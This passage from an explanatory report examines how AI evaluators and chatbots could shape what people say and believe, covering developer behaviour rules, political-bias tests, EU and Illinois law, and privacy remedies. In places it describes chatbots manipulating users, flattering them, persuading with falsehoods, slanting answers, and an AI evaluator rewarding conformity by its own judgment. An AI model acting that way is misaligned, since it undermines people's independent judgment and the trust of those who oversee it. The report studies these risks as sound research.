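AI judges might also be fairer than the people they replace. An AI system that never sees what an employee said in a meeting can't hold a grudge over it, as a manager embarrassed by the remark might. Hedden and Raghavan add that a single algorithm treats people more consistently and may make discrimination easier to find, because investigators can trace every decision to one ranking.

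The evidence from pymetrics supports only part of this argument. The company tried to remove bias from its models, and across all applications it recommended Black applicants 90% as often as White applicants. Under US guidelines, a ratio below 80% can prompt an investigation. But when Bommasani and colleagues examined each position separately, 10.6% of the positions with enough data had a statistically significant ratio below 80% for Black applicants. They found this by examining millions of decisions from one company, and could hardly have done the same with thousands of human recruiters. The study did not test whether the models ignored applicants' opinions, and equal treatment of racial groups would not show that they did.

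### A conditional forecast

If all four assumptions held, people would probably become more careful about subjects they thought the evaluator or its owner cared about. Most of the change would be compliance. All-or-nothing penalties, such as dismissal, would silence many people with moderate objections first, so the remaining critics would seem more extreme than the discontented public as a whole. Others might then avoid criticising the institution because they did not want to resemble those critics.

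The size of the effect is unknown, because no experiment has let an AI system control a meaningful part of people's income and measured what they then said about politics. The numbers in Daymude and colleagues' model illustrate a mechanism and are not estimates of real people's boldness.

The effect would be much smaller if people could easily change employers or platforms, or if they had good reason to believe that the evaluator never saw their opinions. Some people might then speak more freely than they do under a human boss.

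In the next few years, pressure to conform seems more likely to come from institutions using AI than from AI systems acting on their own judgment, because governments and employers already have reasons to discourage certain opinions and AI makes those opinions easier to find. People would at least know which institution to please or blame. If an AI system used its own judgment, people would have to guess what it rewarded, and a new version might reward something else. Some would respond by saying as little as possible. Others would copy whoever had recently done well, so a group could come to share an opinion that neither its members nor the AI system had favoured.

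## What developers, laws and institutions can do

An employee who hides an opinion from an AI evaluator needs to know that speaking is safe. A voter whose opinion shifted because a chatbot left out half the arguments needs better information, and a promise of safety would not help. The main remedies address different problems, and the evidence for them is uneven:

| Remedy | Problem it addresses | What it mainly protects | Evidence so far |
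|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings about bias | Slanted writing assistants | Belief | Failed in experiments |
| Choosing among several AI drafts | AI text that exaggerates the writer's opinion | Expression | Halved the exaggeration, but writers liked the drafts less |
| Limiting chatbots to accurate claims | Persuasion with falsehoods | Belief | Made chatbots worse at promoting conspiracy theories |
| Including AI agents that dissent | Apparent unanimity | Both | People followed split panels less often |
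| Rules for even-handed answers | Latent bias and manipulation | Belief | Developers test the answers, not their effect on users |
| Rules against flattery | Sycophancy | Belief | Less agreeable chatbots left people readier to mend a quarrel |
| Secret ballots and anonymous channels | Fear of being identified | Expression | Writing answers down reduced conformity in a small experiment |
| Separating assistants from evaluators | Fear that an employer will use what people confide | Both | Indirect |
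| A human final decision | Guessing what an AI rewards | Expression | Halved the change in how applicants described themselves |
| A choice of providers | One evaluator that can block every job | Both | Hiring data only |

### What developers tell their models to do

Anthropic and OpenAI publish descriptions of how they want their models to behave. Anthropic trains its models using *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which dates from January. OpenAI uses its *Model Spec* (2025) in a similar way for the models behind ChatGPT and revises it often, most recently in August 2026.

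Anthropic and OpenAI both want users to think for themselves. Anthropic asks Claude to be wary of promoting its own views, because it talks with so many people that a small nudge could make opinions across society more alike. Anthropic accepts that people will rely on Claude for some things, as they rely on a doctor or an encyclopedia, provided that their trust depends on how reliable Claude is. OpenAI forbids its models to steer users toward an agenda of their own, and counts selective emphasis and refusing to discuss a controversial topic as steering.

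Anthropic allows Claude to change people's minds with evidence, sound arguments and appeals to emotion that are accurate and relevant. It rules out techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses. As a rule of thumb, Claude should suspect manipulation if it would be uncomfortable telling the person how it is influencing them, or if it expects them to be upset when they find out. A chatbot that secured small commitments to win a signature on a petition, as in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiment, would probably fail this test. One that overwhelmed people with dozens of accurate claims might pass, even if they were persuaded mainly by the number of claims.

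Anthropic and OpenAI both ask their models to be balanced by default on contested political questions. Anthropic wants Claude not to volunteer political opinions, much as most professionals don't when dealing with the public, and to make the best case for most viewpoints when asked. OpenAI tells its models to describe the arguments about euthanasia without taking a stance, but to say clearly that slavery and genocide are wrong.

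Anthropic and OpenAI have rules on flattery that are stricter than ordinary manners. Anthropic tells Claude not to tell even white lies, and treats deliberately vague answers meant to placate people as a kind of dishonesty. OpenAI says that the facts in an answer should not depend on how the user phrases the question, and that the model should not change its position just to agree with the user.

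Businesses that build products on these models can change many of the defaults. In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer tells a chatbot to oppose affirmative action, and OpenAI acknowledges that the user may not know about the instruction. For ChatGPT, OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) repeats a promise never to use hidden system instructions to compromise objectivity on purpose. People therefore have more protection in ChatGPT than in another company's app that runs on the same model.

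Anthropic also addresses the danger that governments will no longer need officials who might refuse an order. It wants Claude to refuse to help suppress or persecute political dissidents, even if Anthropic makes the request, much as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. This could hinder a government that depended on Claude, but that government could switch to a model without such a rule. Anthropic absolutely bans Claude from helping with only the most extreme attempts to seize power, and leaves Claude to judge other cases.

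None of these rules guarantees the behaviour it describes. OpenAI says its models do not yet fully follow the Model Spec, partly because training can't cover every situation. In March 2026 it released test scenarios based on the Spec and reported that newer models comply more often than older ones. Part of that gain comes from judging the older models by newer rules.

### Testing political even-handedness

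OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 questions, which cover 100 topics in five versions each, from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. On immigration, the neutral version asks about the border's role in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy. The mildly liberal version asks why conservatives oppose immigrants arriving from the south, and the mildly conservative one asks about the costs of an open border. The strongly liberal version calls border policy racist and mentions dying children. The strongly conservative version describes immigration as an invasion and asks why the army isn't stopping it.

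GPT-5 grades each answer for five kinds of bias. An answer to the question about an invasion could fail in these ways:

| Kind of bias | How an answer might show it |
|---|---|
| Dismissing the user | It puts "invaded" in mocking quotation marks |
| Escalating | It agrees that the country is under attack and adds angrier language |
| Giving a personal political opinion | It says, "I think we should send troops" |
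| One-sided coverage | It gives only the arguments for using the army, or only those against |
| Refusing | It declines to discuss immigration |

In October 2025, OpenAI reported the results of a political bias test in which a grader scores a model's answers from 0 (no bias) to 1. A good answer to a question about sending soldiers to the border, for example, might explain what they can legally do there and why people disagree about sending them. OpenAI's GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors, whose worst results were 0.107 for GPT-4o and 0.138 for o3. The models stayed close to neutral on calm questions but showed more bias on emotional ones, and strongly liberal questions produced more bias than strongly conservative ones.

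OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses to real users showed any political bias. Most of those responses weren't about politics, so the rate among political responses could be much higher. If one response in 100 concerned politics, up to 1% of the political responses could be biased.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) tested models on 1,350 pairs of requests from opposing sides, such as requests to argue for and against a party's healthcare policy. A model loses marks if it writes three careful paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other. Gemini 2.5 Pro treated both sides evenly in 97% of pairs, Grok 4 in 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 in 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 94%, GPT-5 in 89% and Llama 4 in 66%. These figures are a year old, and current models may score differently.

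Anthropic tested Claude with its usual system prompt, which included instructions to be even-handed, but tested GPT-5 and Gemini without a system prompt, so their scores in the ranking are not directly comparable. The company acknowledges that such prompts can make a considerable difference. A product can therefore be slanted even when the model it is built on scores well. Grok did very well in the ranking, but a single guideline slanted its output on abortion in X's "Explain this post" feature.

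Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers, including its own. When GPT-5 graded a sample, the two models agreed on even-handedness 92% of the time, compared with 85% for human graders in a similar exercise. But agreement doesn't prove the grades are right. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude Appendix* reports that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user asked.

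Both tests also leave out situations that matter for people's opinions. Anthropic tested single replies, mostly on American politics, and its tasks did not include polishing a user's own post, even though models can slant these edits differently from their direct answers. Neither company measured whether users' opinions changed. An experiment could give people versions of a chatbot that scored differently on these tests and check whether the more even-handed version changes their opinions less.

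### Whether neutrality can be defined

Anthropic says there is no agreed definition of political bias and no consensus on how to measure it. OpenAI has a definition it can use to score answers for bias, but even the example answers its researchers wrote to demonstrate objectivity did not score zero.

Balance is difficult partly because it can mean treating both sides equally or giving each side the attention its evidence deserves. If 18 of 20 good studies find that a policy reduces the supply of housing, equal treatment would give both sides the same space, while proportional treatment would give most of it to the side those 18 studies support. Anthropic uses paired requests to test for equal treatment. Under OpenAI's Model Spec, a view should get attention in proportion to its acceptance and the evidence for it.

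The two ideas conflict less once requests are sorted by type. Users who ask for the best case for or against the policy should get equally good help with either side. If they ask whether it reduces the housing supply, they should learn what most studies found. But many questions mix facts with values, and someone still has to decide which subjects are open to reasonable disagreement.

Deciding which answers count as neutral is political. Fortune (2025) discussed Anthropic's work on even-handedness in the context of the Trump administration's campaign against "woke AI". A government that could make this decision could push every large chatbot in the same direction, and the companies could describe the result as removing bias.

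The tests can still be useful. A model that writes a persuasive essay for one party but refuses to write one for the other is biased by almost any definition. Developers could improve on automated grading by asking supporters of each side whether the model described their view fairly. Anthropic already wants Claude to describe political views in terms that the people who hold them would recognise.

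### Correcting people without steering them

OpenAI's first Model Spec, in May 2024, included the default "Don't try to change anyone's mind". Taken literally, this would stop a chatbot from correcting someone who is wrong about a fact.

In the 2025 version, OpenAI gives the example of a user who thinks the Earth is flat. The model should mention the scientific consensus without scolding. If the user replies that the horizon looks flat, the model should explain why it does, and might add that a departing ship's hull disappears before its masts. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the August 2026 update clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises.

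OpenAI still says the model should never intend to persuade anyone in such cases, but good evidence can persuade people whatever the intention. Avoiding all influence would also rule out benefits like those of Costello and colleagues' chatbot, which weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories.

Suppose a user writes that crime has doubled and the city should hire more police. If crime has fallen, the chatbot should say so, and the user may become less keen on hiring police. The chatbot can still let the user decide how much tax they would pay for safety. Anthropic and OpenAI both judge influence mainly by how a model influences people, so a chatbot could follow their rules and still shift millions of people's opinions in the same direction. That is acceptable if the facts are right, but a factual error repeated across many conversations would shift opinions in the same way.

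### What the law covers

Since February 2, 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. A chatbot with a latent bias that shifts a voter's opinion by two points would probably fall outside the ban, because nobody chose the technique and the harm to that voter would be hard to prove.

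The Act also bans systems that infer emotions at work or in schools, except for medical or safety reasons. An employer can't use software to look for anger in call-centre workers' voices, for example. But the European Commission's guidelines limit the ban to systems that use biometric data, such as faces and voices, so it doesn't cover software that looks for resentment in the wording of staff emails. The Act's similar ban on inferring political opinions from biometric data doesn't stop a system from guessing them from someone's posts about music and sport.

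Another ban, on social scoring, comes closer to covering the reputation scores that could make people afraid to speak. It applies when a system rates people on their social behaviour or personal characteristics and the score leads to them being treated badly in an unrelated part of life, or more harshly than their behaviour justifies.

Systems that filter job applications, evaluate candidates, monitor workers or influence promotions and dismissals are generally "high-risk" under the Act. Employers will have to tell workers before they use such a system and assign competent people to oversee it. These duties were due to apply in August 2026, but an amendment in force since July 27, 2026 postponed them. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for hiring and worker management, and August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated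 products such as machinery.

The Act also gives people a right to a clear explanation of the part a high-risk system played in a decision that seriously affected them. An explanation could reassure applicants who wrongly thought the system had penalised them for their politics. It could also teach people to conform, because an employee who learns that complaining lowered their "commitment" score will probably warn colleagues not to complain.

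Europeans who want a decision reconsidered, not just explained, can turn to the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. When a company makes an important decision about someone by automated means alone, it must usually let that person contest the result and have a human review it. In 2023 the EU's highest court ruled that a credit score can count as such a decision if a lender relies on it heavily, so companies can't always avoid these rules by having a human sign off at the end. The GDPR also restricts the use of data that reveals political opinions.

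Since January 1, 2026, Illinois employers have had to tell workers and applicants when they use AI in decisions such as hiring, promotion and dismissal. They may not use AI in a way that discriminates by race, sex, religion or other protected characteristics, but political opinion is not one of these. The rule also gives applicants no right to an explanation or a human review.

Telling people only that an AI will assess them could increase conformity. When Goergen and colleagues told participants this, they adapted to what they guessed the AI would reward. A notice might work better if it also listed what the system measures and ignores. An employer could test this by randomly giving applicants either the short notice or the fuller one.

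### Ballots and anonymous channels

A secret ballot removes the link between a person and their vote. It protects voters best when they can't prove how they voted, even if they want to. If secrecy were optional, an employer could ask for proof and treat anyone who refused as an opponent, much as American visa officers may treat a private social media account as a sign of evasiveness. Photographs of completed ballots weaken this protection because they can serve as proof.

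Secret ballots let people vote for what they believe without pressure from others, but they don't stop AI systems from influencing those beliefs. Someone persuaded by a slanted chatbot will vote for the view they now sincerely hold. A ballot also records only a choice, so nobody hears the voter's objections.

Anonymous comments preserve those objections, but AI makes it easier to guess who wrote them. In a team of eight, one unusual phrase may be enough to identify the writer. An organisation could have an AI paraphrase every comment, which would hide the writer's style but might also change the meaning, as the attempts to correct students' grammar did.

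Where an organisation needs only numbers, it can protect people even from someone who reads every answer. In a method that the statistician Stanley Warner developed from an idea he published in 1965, and which now exists in several versions, chance hides the meaning of each response. In one simple version, employees privately toss a coin before answering whether they oppose a policy. Those who get heads say yes whatever they think, and those who get tails answer truthfully. If s is the share who oppose the policy, the expected share of yes answers is

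p = 0.5 + 0.5s, so s = 2p − 1

If 130 of 200 employees say yes, p is 0.65 and the estimate is that 30% oppose the policy. Only about 46% of those who said yes really oppose it, so a yes is weak evidence of any one person's view. The method makes the estimate less precise and, as with Deutsch and Gerard's anonymous booths, people must understand it well enough to trust it.

### Separate systems, appeals and choice

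Many people now use an AI assistant at work to draft difficult messages or think through a disagreement with their manager. If their employer's evaluation system has access to those conversations, they have reason to censor themselves even when talking to the assistant. Storing the conversations in a system that managers can't open protects employees better than a promise not to look.

The evidence for keeping employees' AI chats out of evaluation systems is indirect. People told a computer more about themselves when they thought no human was controlling it, but they adapted their self-descriptions to an AI that assessed them. A direct test would give employees the same assistant, tell a random half that the evaluation system could read their chats, and compare what the two groups discussed. Keeping chats separate may protect what people believe as well as what they say, because people often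 work out what they think by voicing doubts they are not ready to defend.

Appeals to a human help only if the reviewer can overturn the decision and is willing to disagree with the AI. Reviewers should write down their own judgement before they see the AI's. People often abandon a correct answer when AI systems contradict it, and they are harder to sway once they have committed to an answer. An appeal also does little to reassure an employee if the manager they complained about will hear it.

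A choice of employers or platforms helps people only if their evaluators make different judgments. Regulators could check this by sending the same fictional applications to several systems and counting how many candidates all of them reject. They could also vary a political remark in the applications to see whether expressing an opinion hurts a candidate's chances with one system or with all of them.

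Having a choice of chatbots has a less certain effect on what people believe. If people use chatbots with different slants, the chatbots' errors are less likely to push the whole public one way. But people may choose the chatbot that agrees with them, and then the two sides of public opinion could move further apart even if the average stayed the same.
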